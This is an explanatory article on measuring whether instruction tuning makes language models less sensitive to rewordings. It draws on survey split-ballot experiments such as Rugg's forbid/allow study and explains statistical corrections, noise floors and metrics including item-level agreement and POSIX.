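# Measuring whether instruction tuning reduces a language model's sensitivity to wording

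## The question and the terms it needs

Wording sensitivity is how much a language model's answers change when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. For example, a school science question with wind and snow among its options could be worded "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", "Which of these is not a type of precipitation?" or, with a typo, "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" The correct answer to all three is wind, so a model that picks wind for two of them and snow for the other is sensitive to wording. In *perturber*, a paper describing a software tool for rewording test questions, Tran (2026) recorded a model that chose wind for the original question and snow for the misspelt one.

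Flips like this matter to anyone who compares models by their test scores. According to Tran, a single kind of rewording reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). Flips also matter to researchers who ask models opinion questions. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers change with the form of a question, and they measure the effect with split-ballot experiments, which give different wordings to randomly chosen halves of a sample.

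Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, ought to make models less sensitive to wording, because it teaches them to respond to what a user intends. Whether it does has to be tested, and the test is tricky because a model can score as less sensitive for reasons that have little to do with understanding requests more consistently.

### From predicting text to following instructions

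A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. A model with only this training is a base model. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

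A base model continues text rather than replying to it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

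The first part of that further training is usually instruction tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on pairs of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows and works on whole responses. People compare several responses to one request, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both stages to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. They wanted a model that acts "in accordance with the user's intention", which training to predict the next token of a web page does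 not guarantee.

A tuned model is one that has had instruction tuning, with or without RLHF. Post-training is all training after the base model, and today it often includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of several kinds of training.

The product above becomes tiny for long texts, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more likely the text. A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The distribution is sharp when one answer gets nearly all the probability.

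A program writes text by drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

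The temperature setting affects what a wording experiment can detect. Above zero, a model may answer the same wording differently on two tries, and researchers have to separate this chance variation from the effect of the wording. Temperature zero removes most of the chance variation, but it also hides how close the second most likely answer was. Some variation also remains. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for random numbers on two machines with different number formats. At temperature zero, the machines agreed on the most likely answer in 117 of 125 comparisons. In the other eight, a rounding difference was enough to change which of two nearly tied answers ranked first.

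### Why tuning might help, and why it might not

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it has good reason to respond to wording, which is evidence of what kind of text it is reading. A misspelt question, for example, is more likely to come from a chat log than from a textbook, and different text tends to follow it. Instruction tuning changes the task. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) point out in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* that instruction data contains many surface forms of the same expected behaviour, so the training should push a model to treat them alike.

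Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this reasoning in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They collected 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, trained versions of one model on more or fewer prompts per dataset, and measured how widely accuracy varied across prompts on tasks absent from the training. Training on one prompt per dataset raised accuracy but did not reliably narrow the variation. Compared with one prompt, an average of 5.7 narrowed it on 7 of 11 test datasets, and adding prompts that reversed the task, such as writing a question for a given answer, narrowed it again on 8 of 11. Training on more datasets did not consistently help. These results fit the idea that varied phrasing is what reduces sensitivity, but the evidence is weak. If each dataset were equally likely to show more or less variation, seven or more of eleven would show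 less about 27% of the time. Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates per dataset to keep their model from overfitting to any one of them, and found that the number of templates had almost no effect on performance. However, they reported performance in that experiment as accuracy, which can stay the same while sensitivity changes.

Instruction tuning might not reduce sensitivity to wording, because a model can do well in training by learning what to do when particular phrases appear. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for familiar kinds of task. Five tuned models were on average 2.2 to 5.6 points less accurate with the new instructions than with instructions from their training data. One model did better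 with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one, which suggests that it responded partly to how familiar a phrase was rather than to what it meant. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

### When a difference in wording is irrelevant

Any rewording changes the tokens that reach the model, so comparing tokens cannot show whether a difference should matter. A difference can be treated as irrelevant when the person asking would accept exactly the same answers to both wordings. Researchers approximate this criterion in several ways. *AgentDiff* (2026) requires that the correct answer stay the same and uses a judge to discard variants that change the question. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) counts spelling errors, rewordings and format changes among the variations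 that preserve intent. Tran had a language model judge whether the meaning stayed the same.

These tests can disagree. Adding an emotionally urgent sentence before a question doesn't change the correct answer, but Tran's judge tended to rate the message as changed. Across all the rewordings that Tran's catalogue lists as harmless, the judge rated the meaning as unchanged 67% of the time, compared with 15% for deliberate changes of content. The trial used only six input texts, so these figures are rough, but they are a reason to check rewordings labelled "meaning-preserving". Opinion questions have no correct answer, so only the tests of meaning and intent apply to them.

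Four types of change are worth keeping apart.

Typos change only spelling, as when "What best describes skin?" becomes "Whaft best describeSS skin?" One of the models in Tran's examples changed its answer from "flexible" to "brittle" after that edit. A reader can easily recover the intended words, so the edit is irrelevant. However, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which applies typos at three strengths, acknowledges that the heavier ones may destroy information the task depends on.

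Template changes alter the fixed text and formatting around a question, for example by replacing "Question:" and "Answer:" with "Q:" and "A:", or a space with a line break. These are the clearest examples of irrelevant changes, with a few exceptions. Marking a passage as computer code, for instance, can suggest that the model should treat it as code.

A paraphrase changes the words that carry the meaning but is meant to keep the meaning the same. For example, in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had models judge search results. One instruction began "Does the passage answer the query?" and another was worded "Your task is to decide whether the passage answers the query." Paraphrases need more checking than typos or template changes because near-synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing. The main distinction in *AgentDiff* is between rewrites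 of meaning-bearing words and changes of presentation.

Some changes to a prompt add or remove information, and the model is not at fault if its answer then changes. For example, if a classification request no longer lists the permitted labels, the model must guess what kind of answer the user wants, and different guesses are reasonable. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes a significant part of the instability researchers observe to such underspecified prompts.

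People can disagree about whether a reworded instruction is a paraphrase or adds a requirement, and two of Choi's training instructions show why. One tells the model to decide whether a passage answers the query. The other adds that the passage must answer it "directly and substantially", with "a clear, dedicated answer". Choi treats them as versions of one task, and for most passages they are. But a passage that answers the query in a single buried clause is relevant under the first instruction and arguably irrelevant under the second, so a model that changes its label there is following the instructions. Only changes on clear-cut passages count against the model, so whether this difference in wording should affect the label depends on the passage as well as the instruction.

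### Four ways sensitivity can look lower without being lower

Suppose researchers use only irrelevant rewordings and a tuned model scores as less sensitive than its base model. Four other explanations could still account for this result, and each implies a prediction that an experiment can check.

Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings, its accuracy spread (the highest accuracy minus the lowest) is zero, even if the second wording turned 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Tran saw this on a smaller scale in a test of 1,172 questions, where swapping easily confused words barely moved accuracy but changed around fifty answers on every model. The claim to test is that tuning narrows the accuracy spread but leaves item-level agreement (the share of questions answered the same way under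 every wording) unchanged.

Sharpening a model's answer distribution can hide or exaggerate its sensitivity to wording, depending on where the model's preference lies. If a base model says "yes" 80% of the time under one wording and 65% under another, the gap is 15 points. Sharpening both distributions with the equivalent of a temperature of 0.25 changes the figures to 99.6% and 92.2%. This halves the gap, although the wording affects the model's underlying preference as much as before. Near an even split, the same sharpening widens the gap, turning 55% and 45% into 69% and 31%.

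There is good evidence that tuning sharpens a model's probability distribution. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models. In every pair, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly over the numbers it could choose, and its most likely number was often different from the base model's. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave its most likely number, 17, a probability of 18%, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99%. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports the same tendency in written answers. When a base model was sampled ten times per question, all ten answers fell into a single cluster of similar answers for 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for its tuned version.

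Agreement across repeated runs is therefore weak evidence of agreement across wordings. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two very similar prompts for ranking genes. Each prompt could produce nearly the same list on every run, yet for some models the two prompts' lists barely overlapped. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference between the lists may be legitimate. If sharpening explains the lower scores, a tuned model's log-probabilities should shift between wordings as much as its base model's do, once researchers adjust for the difference in sharpness.

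A tuned model may be stable only across wordings like those in its training data. Lambert notes that strong models learn to work with several formats but generally still perform best with one. A study that takes its rewordings from popular benchmarks, or has another language model write them, may test only wordings similar to those in training. If stability does depend on this similarity, the tuned model's advantage over its base model should shrink as the test wordings become less like the training data. Testing this requires access to the training data or newly written wordings.

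A model's answers can also be insensitive to wording because they are insensitive to meaning. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer under every paraphrase. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines invariability as giving the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. The prediction here is that tuning reduces changes of answer both after paraphrases and after edits that ought to change the answer. A real gain in robustness would reduce only the changes after paraphrases. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, has a design that could test this. For each problem, it pairs a paraphrase that keeps every number with an edit that changes exactly one number and so makes the original answer wrong. A model that uses the content of the problem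 should keep its answer after the paraphrase but change it after the edit.

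## How split-ballot experiments measure the effect of wording

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments mainly for opinion questions, because opinions are hard to check. Researchers can compare someone's hourly wage with a payroll record, but no record shows whether that person really favours a law. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) note that split-ballot experiments test whether two wordings give consistent answers but usually cannot identify the better wording.

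### The forbid/allow experiments

Donald Rugg published the best-known example in 1941. He asked half of his respondents, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". A person who opposes such speeches should say no to the first question and yes to the second. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% of Americans would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them, a gap of 21 points.

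*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%, a gap of 16 points. These lower figures probably include people with no opinion in the total, while the higher ones leave them out. If so, this choice alone changed the measured effect by five points. Researchers must likewise choose whether to include a language model's refusals in the total.

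Random assignment rules out who answered which question as the cause of the gap. If Rugg had asked one question in cities and the other in the countryside, the gap might have reflected a difference in politics. Random halves are alike on average in politics, education and every other characteristic, including those nobody measured. If the two halves are also treated the same in every respect except wording, only wording and chance can explain the gap. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, calls any other difference that could explain the result a confound. Placing "forbid" early in a questionnaire and "allow" late would be one.

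Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the forbid/allow experiment in the 1970s and again found more people willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it. In one of their other wording experiments, 59.6% of respondents agreed that "Individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness". When the statement put the blame on social conditions instead, only 43.2% disagreed, although disagreeing expressed the same view. The 16-point difference suggests a tendency to agree, which is a kind of response bias (a regular shift in answers caused by the form of a question).

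In a 1974 telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. One version ended "should he be allowed to speak, or not?" and the other "should he be allowed the freedom to speak, or not?" The word "freedom" raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%.

Later experiments show how much such effects depend on the topic and the respondents. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, report that Klein and colleagues found Rugg's effect in 36 samples from ten countries. But when Silber and colleagues repeated the "freedom" experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries, the effect appeared in only five countries. Changing "forbid" to "not allow" does not always change the results either. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic describes, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35%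 would not allow it. In the same year, however, 19% of Americans thought the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% thought it should not allow them. A single question is therefore a poor guide to the average effect of a change in wording.

### Why people answer equivalent questions differently

Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. On this account, the two questions bring different considerations to mind.

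Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, looked instead at people without a strong view, who may say no to both questions because they are unwilling to endorse either a ban or a permission. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. If this explanation accounts for the whole gap, Rugg's percentages divide into 54% who opposed the speeches under either wording, 25% who accepted them under either wording, and 21% who would have said no to both questions.

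Holleman (2000), in *The forbid/allow asymmetry*, concluded from experiments and a combined analysis of earlier studies that both wordings call up the same attitude. The difference arises when people turn that attitude into an answer, because the verb changes what "yes" and "no" mean. "Yes, forbid" is a stronger statement than "no, don't allow", so someone mildly opposed to the speeches may give the second answer but not the first.

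All three accounts imply that logically equivalent questions can mean different things to the people who read them. Researchers have tried the same wording changes on language models. A model that answers "forbid" and "allow" questions differently may have learned a real difference between the words, so a smaller gap after tuning is not necessarily an improvement. A gap is more likely to be an error when the rewording would not change people's answers.

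### The size of an effect and its error

The estimate of a wording effect is the difference between two proportions:

d = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of respondents who give a particular answer under each wording. For reversed questions such as Rugg's, the analyst first matches the answers that express the same view, so that "no" to allowing counts with "yes" to forbidding. With n₁ and n₂ independent answers, the standard error, which measures how much d would typically vary from sample to sample, is

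SE(d) = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Suppose 500 people answer each wording, and 62% say yes to one and 48% to the other. The difference is 14 points, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.48 × 0.52/500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 8 to 20 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

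Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample. For Schuman and Presser's "freedom" effect of 5.9 points, the confidence interval excludes zero only if about 470 or more people answer each wording.

Even a precise estimate of the difference does not show how many people the wording affected. Krosnick points out that some people may move from yes to no while others move from no to yes, in which case the net change understates the total. In the invented example, the share of people who would answer the two questions differently could be anywhere from 14% to 90%, because each person answered only one wording. Stable accuracy can hide changes in individual answers in the same way.

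### Comparing the effect in two models

A wording effect in a tuned model does not show whether tuning reduced anything. That requires the effect in the base model too, and the quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects:

reduction = d_base − d_tuned

SE(reduction) = √[SE(d_base)² + SE(d_tuned)²]

Suppose the 14-point effect above came from a base model, and its tuned version shows an 8-point effect with a similar standard error. The reduction is 6 points, with a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.1²) = 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15. The data are compatible with a large reduction, no reduction, or a small increase in the effect.

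Researchers can miss this by testing each model separately. If the tuned model's effect had been 6 points, the reduction would be 8 points with a margin of error of 8.6, which is still not distinguishable from zero. But because the tuned model's own interval would just include zero and the base model's clearly would not, researchers might report that only the base model is sensitive to wording.

An experiment like this one would need about 2,100 answers per wording from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point reduction. That is roughly twice as many as it would need to detect a 6-point effect in a single model, because the estimated reduction combines the sampling errors of four proportions instead of two.

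The subtraction also works only if both effects have the same sign. If a rewording raised the base model's "yes" answers by 14 percentage points and lowered the tuned model's by 8, the formula would give a reduction of 22 points, although the size of the effect shrank by only 6. Researchers who want to measure sensitivity regardless of direction compare the absolute values of the effects.

### The noise floor

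Two samples of answers to exactly the same wording will usually differ a little. Once the signs are gone, these chance differences can no longer cancel out, and their average size sets a floor under the measured sensitivity. When the standard error is SE, the average gap between two identical wordings is approximately

SE × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × SE

If a model answers yes half the time and gives 50 answers to each of two identical wordings, the standard error of the difference in yes rates is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.10, so the average absolute gap is about 8 points. A model unaffected by wording would therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 8 points. A real effect of 6 points would raise the average gap to only about 9. With 500 answers per wording, the average gap from chance alone falls to 2.5 points.

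Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested survey wording changes on language models and collected 50 answers per question. They averaged the signed differences, so differences due to chance can cancel across questions. If a study averages only the sizes of the differences, chance keeps the average above zero however many questions the study includes.

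The floor also depends on how evenly the model's answers are split. At 50 answers per wording, it is about 8 points for a model that says yes half the time and about 5 for one that says yes 90% of the time. If tuning turned the first model into the second, the raw gap would shrink by about 3 points on average, which could be mistaken for reduced sensitivity to wording even though wording affected neither model's answers.

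Researchers can measure the gap that sampling noise alone produces by giving the same wording twice and comparing the two batches of answers as if the wordings differed. They can also correct for noise by subtracting the square of the standard error from the square of the observed gap, because the squared observed gap equals, on average, the sum of the squared true gap and the squared standard error. If a model's answer probabilities are available, reading them directly avoids sampling noise.

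### When the respondent is a model

Krosnick gives three reasons not to ask the same people both wordings, although doing so would seem more efficient than dividing them into halves. Respondents may lose patience with a researcher who repeats a question. They may remember their first answer and try to stay consistent with it. They may also assume that the second question must mean something new, since people do not normally ask the same thing twice. For example, asking people how satisfied they are with their lives means much the same as asking how happy they are, if each person gets only one of the questions. But a respondent who has already answered the satisfaction question may take the happiness question to be about mood. One study suggested that 20 minutes between the questions is enough to prevent such effects, but Krosnick doubts that any single interval works for every topic.

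A language model can answer both wordings of a question without remembering the first, as long as each goes into a new conversation. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models about moral dilemmas, sending each question as a separate request. The story of each dilemma stayed the same while the form of the question and its answer options varied. Because the same model answers every question in both wordings, researchers can also count the questions on which its usual answer changes.

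Random assignment is largely unnecessary when the same model answers both wordings of a question, but researchers still have to keep the other conditions equal. For instance, a company may update a model between two batches of questions, so Huang treats the model version and the date as part of what the experiment measures.

The more serious difference is that five hundred people chosen at random provide information about a population, while five hundred answers from one model to one wording only help estimate the probability that the model gives a particular answer to that wording. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise, but it does not show whether the effect would appear on another question, under another paraphrase or in another model.

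Both the questions and the paraphrases must therefore count as samples. A researcher rarely cares about 20 particular questions and one particular rewording of each. The aim is usually to learn about questions and rewordings of that kind, and the standard error has to include the variation among them. Suppose the true wording effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation τ, and sampling adds an error s to the estimate for each question. For an average over K questions,

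SE(average) = √[(τ² + s²)/K]

If τ and s are both 10 points, 20 questions give a standard error of 3.2 points. Collecting 100 times as many answers to each question reduces s to 1 point and the standard error to 2.2. Doubling the number of questions, with the same number of answers to each, also reduces the standard error to about 2.2.

Huang's analysis follows this principle by resampling the dilemmas to compute confidence intervals. The experiment involved 1.35 million requests, but no comparison included more than 18 dilemmas. Huang notes that the requests made the cell estimates stable but did not add degrees of freedom.

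Survey researchers have made the same correction in studies of people. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, analysed 12 experiments in which about 200 people each rated a text, using 13 pairs of opposite Dutch words such as "personal" and "impersonal". Their statistical model separated variation between people from variation between experiments. The difference between positive and negative wordings generalised across the experiments for only five of the 13 pairs. Pooling all the respondents could have made effects peculiar to a few experiments look general.

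Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version can best use a fixed set of questions by giving both models the same questions and paraphrases. They can then calculate the reduction in sensitivity for each question and base the standard error on how much the reductions vary. This comparison removes the instability that a question causes in both models.

### A test that treats paraphrases as the sample

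An A/B test compares two versions of something, such as an advertisement, by showing them to customers. Some companies now use a language model to play many invented customers, known as personas, instead. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, May 2026) shows that the usual statistical tests can produce far too many false alarms in such surveys, and proposes a replacement.

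Their example compares sneakers with boots. A model takes on a persona, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. It reads that a customer wants to buy sneakers and answers yes or no to whether it would be interested too. The experiment uses many personas and several paraphrases of the customer's statement, and runs each combination several times. It then repeats the procedure for boots.

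Paraphrases can shift the answers in two ways. For persona i and paraphrase j of one message, the probability pᵢⱼ of a yes follows

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and pᵢ is the persona's underlying probability of saying yes. The term εᵢⱼ shifts only one persona, while uⱼ shifts all personas in the same direction. Helm and Priebe use ρ for the share of the paraphrase variation that is common to all personas. Their estimates of ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 for nine models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families. They could not estimate it for a tenth model because that model always answered yes.

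The shared shift undermines tests that treat personas as independent. The sign test, for example, counts how many personas prefer sneakers and how many prefer boots. It assumes that if there is no real preference, 50 personas are like 50 separate coin tosses. But if the sneaker paraphrases happen to sound more appealing, most of the 50 will lean towards sneakers, and the test will show a preference that comes only from the wording.

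To measure how often false alarms occur, Helm and Priebe divided paraphrases about sneakers into two groups and compared the groups as if they were different messages. Any significant result was a false alarm, and a valid test at the usual threshold should give one in about 5% of trials. With 50 personas, five paraphrases and five repeats, the sign test gave false alarms in 35% to 71% of trials, depending on the model (again excluding the model that always answered yes).

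Their replacement is a permutation test that makes the paraphrase the unit of analysis:

1. For each paraphrase number j, calculate the share of yes answers to message A minus the share for message B, averaged over all personas and repeats.
2. Average these differences over the paraphrases to get the observed effect.
3. Reverse the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random, as if the labels A and B had been swapped, and calculate the average again.
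4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed effect.

A shift that affects all personas now counts once per paraphrase instead of once per persona. In the same trials, the new test gave false alarms 2% to 7% of the time.

The formal argument is weaker than the experiment. In Helm and Priebe's equations, paraphrase j shifts messages A and B by the same amount. If there were no real preference, the shifts would cancel when the messages are compared, and the sign test would remain valid, contrary to their theorem. The false alarms arise when each message has its own paraphrases, as in the sneaker experiment and in most practical uses.

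The test also needs at least six paraphrases to reach the 5% threshold. Five differences have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so an exact calculation cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or 6.25%. Helm and Priebe report some significant results with five paraphrases, which an exact calculation could not have produced.

For a fixed number of requests, adding paraphrases also improved detection more than adding repeated answers. With 50 personas, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of trials with five paraphrases and 20 repeats, and in every trial with 20 paraphrases and five repeats.

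The result still depends on which paraphrases are in the sample. Helm and Priebe had a language model write and check their paraphrases. The 50 statements about sneakers include one about "running shoes" and another about "comfortable athletic shoes". A persona could reasonably want one and not the other, so some of the variation attributed to wording may reflect a difference in the product.

Helm and Priebe designed the test to find a preference despite variation in wording, whereas a study of tuning measures that variation. Researchers could still adapt the sign-flipping step. For each question, they would calculate how much smaller the wording effect is in the tuned model than in the base model, after removing the noise floor. If tuning made no difference, and the two models' answers were about equally noisy, each reduction would be as likely to be negative as positive. Flipping the signs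 at random would then show how often chance produces an average reduction as large as the one observed.

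## Numerical measures of wording sensitivity

Machine-learning researchers usually measure wording sensitivity on questions that have correct answers, and they try many wordings instead of two. They then reduce each model's table of answers to a single number. The table below shows invented answers from one model to six multiple-choice questions, each asked in three wordings.

| Question | Correct answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
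|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | B |
| 3 | B | B | D | B |
| 4 | D | A | D | D |
| 5 | A | C | C | C |
| 6 | B | A | C | D |

### Accuracy spread and standard deviation

The model gets three of the six questions right under every wording, so its accuracy is always 50%. Its accuracy spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest, is zero. Sclar, Choi and colleagues introduced this measure in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) to study changes in prompt template.

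The standard deviation of accuracy takes every wording into account, not just the best and the worst:

SD = √[Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² / (K − 1)]

Here aₖ is the accuracy under wording k, ā is the average accuracy and K is the number of wordings. Choi measures sensitivity to instructions this way. In the invented table, the standard deviation is also zero, even though the model changed its answer to four of the six questions, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

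The accuracy spread tends to grow as researchers try more wordings, because each new one may be the best or the worst so far. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is 3.4 points for two wordings, 9.2 for ten and 13.5 for fifty. Sclar and colleagues note that the ten templates they sampled per task give only a lower bound on the true spread. Two models' spreads are therefore comparable only if both models received the same number of wordings, and preferably the same wordings. The standard deviation does not grow this way. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports it instead of the spread because a single unusual wording can determine the spread.

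Both measures depend on the number of questions in the test. Suppose a model gets each question right under a random 60% of wordings, independently of the other questions. On a test of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings is then √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. On a test of 10,000, it is only 0.5 points, even though the model's answers to individual questions vary just as much. On a long test, both measures therefore mainly detect wordings that raise or lower accuracy on many questions at once.

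### Agreement on individual questions

In the table, the model answers only questions 1 and 5 the same way under every wording, so item-level agreement is 33%.

If the model had answered question 4 correctly under wording 1, agreement would rise to 50%, and accuracy under that wording would rise from 50% to 67%. The accuracy spread would increase from zero to 17 points and the standard deviation from zero to 10. The model would therefore look more consistent when measured by agreement but less consistent on the other two measures.

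A real model's average accuracy can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change with the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, with no randomness in token selection. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one set of factual questions correctly in their original wording. Scoring each question by the model's most frequent result across paraphrases gave an accuracy of 38.4%. But for 29.7% of the questions, its result varied between correct, incorrect and not attempted. In multiple-choice tests, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of questions on average.

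Like the accuracy spread, item-level agreement depends on the number of wordings. If a model gives its usual answer under 95% of wordings, it will do so under all of three wordings for 86% of questions, but under all of twenty for only 36%. Pairwise agreement avoids this problem. It is the probability that two different wordings, picked at random, get the same answer. For one question,

agreement = Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [K(K − 1)]

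where n_c is the number of wordings that received answer c. Question 2 received C twice and B once, so its pairwise agreement is (2 × 1)/(3 × 2), or one third. The average over the table is 50%.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same answer. The model gave three different wrong answers to question 6. If only correctness matters, this question counts as stable and item-level agreement rises from 33% to 50%. Faghih and colleagues grade factual answers this way, so two different wrong answers count as agreeing. For math problems, they also report results in which they count each wrong number as a separate answer, and these show more variation.

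*Flip-Flop Consistency* and Faghih and colleagues keep agreement separate from accuracy. *RoParQ* (2025) combines them by calculating the standard deviation of accuracy across each question's paraphrases, then averaging over questions. Because it measures variation within each question before averaging, gains on one question cannot cancel losses on another. In the invented table, the average is about 0.24 instead of zero, if the variance is the mean squared deviation. *RoParQ* then takes the negative base-2 logarithm of this average, so each extra point means half as much variation.

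None of these measures shows how close an answer came to changing. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to solve a French problem by dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. Removing some accents from the text changed the probability of the correct answer but not the model's choice. Removing more accents changed the choice as well. An agreement measure detects only the change in choice.

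### POSIX

POSIX, a sensitivity index that Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed, uses probabilities to detect such shifts. A model receives N wordings of one request, x₁ to x_N, and writes a response to each, y₁ to y_N. Its sensitivity on that request is

ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log[P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

The terms work as follows:

- P(yⱼ | xⱼ) is the probability of a response under the wording that produced it, and P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability of the same response under another wording. If wording makes no difference, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.
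- The logarithm gives a doubling and a halving of the probability the same size, and the absolute value stops them from cancelling out.
- Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by it keeps long responses from scoring higher just because they contain more tokens.
- The two sums cover every pairing of a response with a wording. Pairing a response with its own wording adds zero, so dividing by N(N − 1) gives the average over the other pairings.

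POSIX is the average of ψ over all requests in a dataset. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Paris" under two wordings, with a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other. Both terms equal log 2, so ψ is 0.69, even though item-level agreement is perfect.

Chatterjee and colleagues designed the POSIX index partly because accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer each time the prompt is reworded. POSIX can usually distinguish them, and it also works for open-ended requests. Using POSIX, they found that instruction tuning does not necessarily reduce sensitivity to wording.

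POSIX does not take correctness into account, and it can count a harmless change in the response's phrasing as sensitivity. If a model answers "Paris" to one wording and "The capital is Paris" to another, each response may be unlikely under the other wording even though both mean the same thing. Dividing by response length can hide an important change. If a rewording makes one decisive token in a 30-token response 20 times less likely and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, that response adds only (log 20)/30, or 0.10, to the average. A one-token answer adds the same amount when its probability changes by about 10%.

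The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities and many extra computations. Chatterjee and colleagues used 20 variants of each original request. With that many, researchers have to score each of the 21 responses under the 20 other wordings, for a total of 420 scores per original request.

### Models that are consistently wrong

A model that always chooses option A has an accuracy spread of zero and perfect item-level agreement. If its confidence in A is also constant, its POSIX is zero. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests a baseline of this kind on factual knowledge. For each type of fact, such as the network that first broadcast a television series, the baseline always gives the most common answer. It was 100% consistent across paraphrases and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, an early language model that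 fills in missing words, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate.

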